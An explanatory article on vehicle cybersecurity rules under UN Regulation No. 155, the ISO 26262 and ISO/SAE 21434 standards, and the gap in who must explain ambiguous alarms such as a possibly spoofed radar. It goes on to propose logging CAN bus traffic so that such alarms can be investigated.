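Many countries require manufacturers to meet *UN Regulation No. 155* (*Official Journal of the European Union*, 2025) before they can sell a new vehicle type. Manufacturers must take measures to "detect and prevent cyber-attacks" and provide "data forensic capability" so that investigators can analyse attempted and successful attacks. They must also monitor vehicles after registration, deal with threats "within a reasonable timeframe" and report on their monitoring at least once a year.

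The main text sets no minimum detection rate, maximum false alarm rate or time limit for a vehicle's response. It also doesn't say whether a car should slow down, stop or continue after an alarm. Manufacturers have to justify these choices through their own risk assessments and tests.

A central idea in ISO 26262, the standard on failures of vehicle electronics, is the time between a fault and a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism intervenes. The car must detect the fault and respond within that time. ISO/SAE 21434 deals with security, including how much harm an attack could do, how feasible it is, and how a company monitors and responds to incidents. The UN regulation mentions both standards only in a footnote, as examples of what approval staff should know.

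The current version of the regulation, with Supplement 3, came into force on 10 January 2025 and covers motorcycles as well as cars, lorries and trailers. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 155* page, France and others proposed changes in early 2026 for vehicles that another company modifies or completes, and in May a UN working group was considering separate approval for components. None of these proposals covers how a car should respond to an ambiguous alarm.

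### An alarm that nobody owns

Suppose a car's radar and camera give different distances to the vehicle ahead. Following the safety team's procedure for a misaligned radar, the car disables the radar and stores a fault code. The security team looks for failed authentication or unusual network traffic, finds neither, and leaves the problem to the safety team. A garage then tests the radar, finds that it works and returns the car. If someone was spoofing the radar from outside, both teams have missed the attack despite following their procedures.

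The two standards call for safety and security teams to communicate, so this failure is avoidable. But communication is not enough if neither team has to explain the alarm. A fault code can be a symptom of an attack. The regulation's list of threats includes attacks that cause faults in a control unit by flooding it with messages, as well as unauthorised changes to diagnostic data and deletion of event logs.

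It makes sense for the manufacturer to be responsible for unexplained alarms. The UK's Vehicle Certification Agency explains in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under the regulation, and that they must manage the risks from their suppliers. A manufacturer could make one team responsible for every unexplained alarm until it has ruled out either a fault or an attack.

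That team would need data from alarms that first looked like ordinary faults. Storing a CAN message's identifier, time and contents takes about 16 bytes, so recording a bus that carries 2,000 messages a second takes roughly 2 megabytes a minute. A car could easily keep the messages from the minute before every unexplained alarm, preferably in storage that the rest of the vehicle's software cannot erase.
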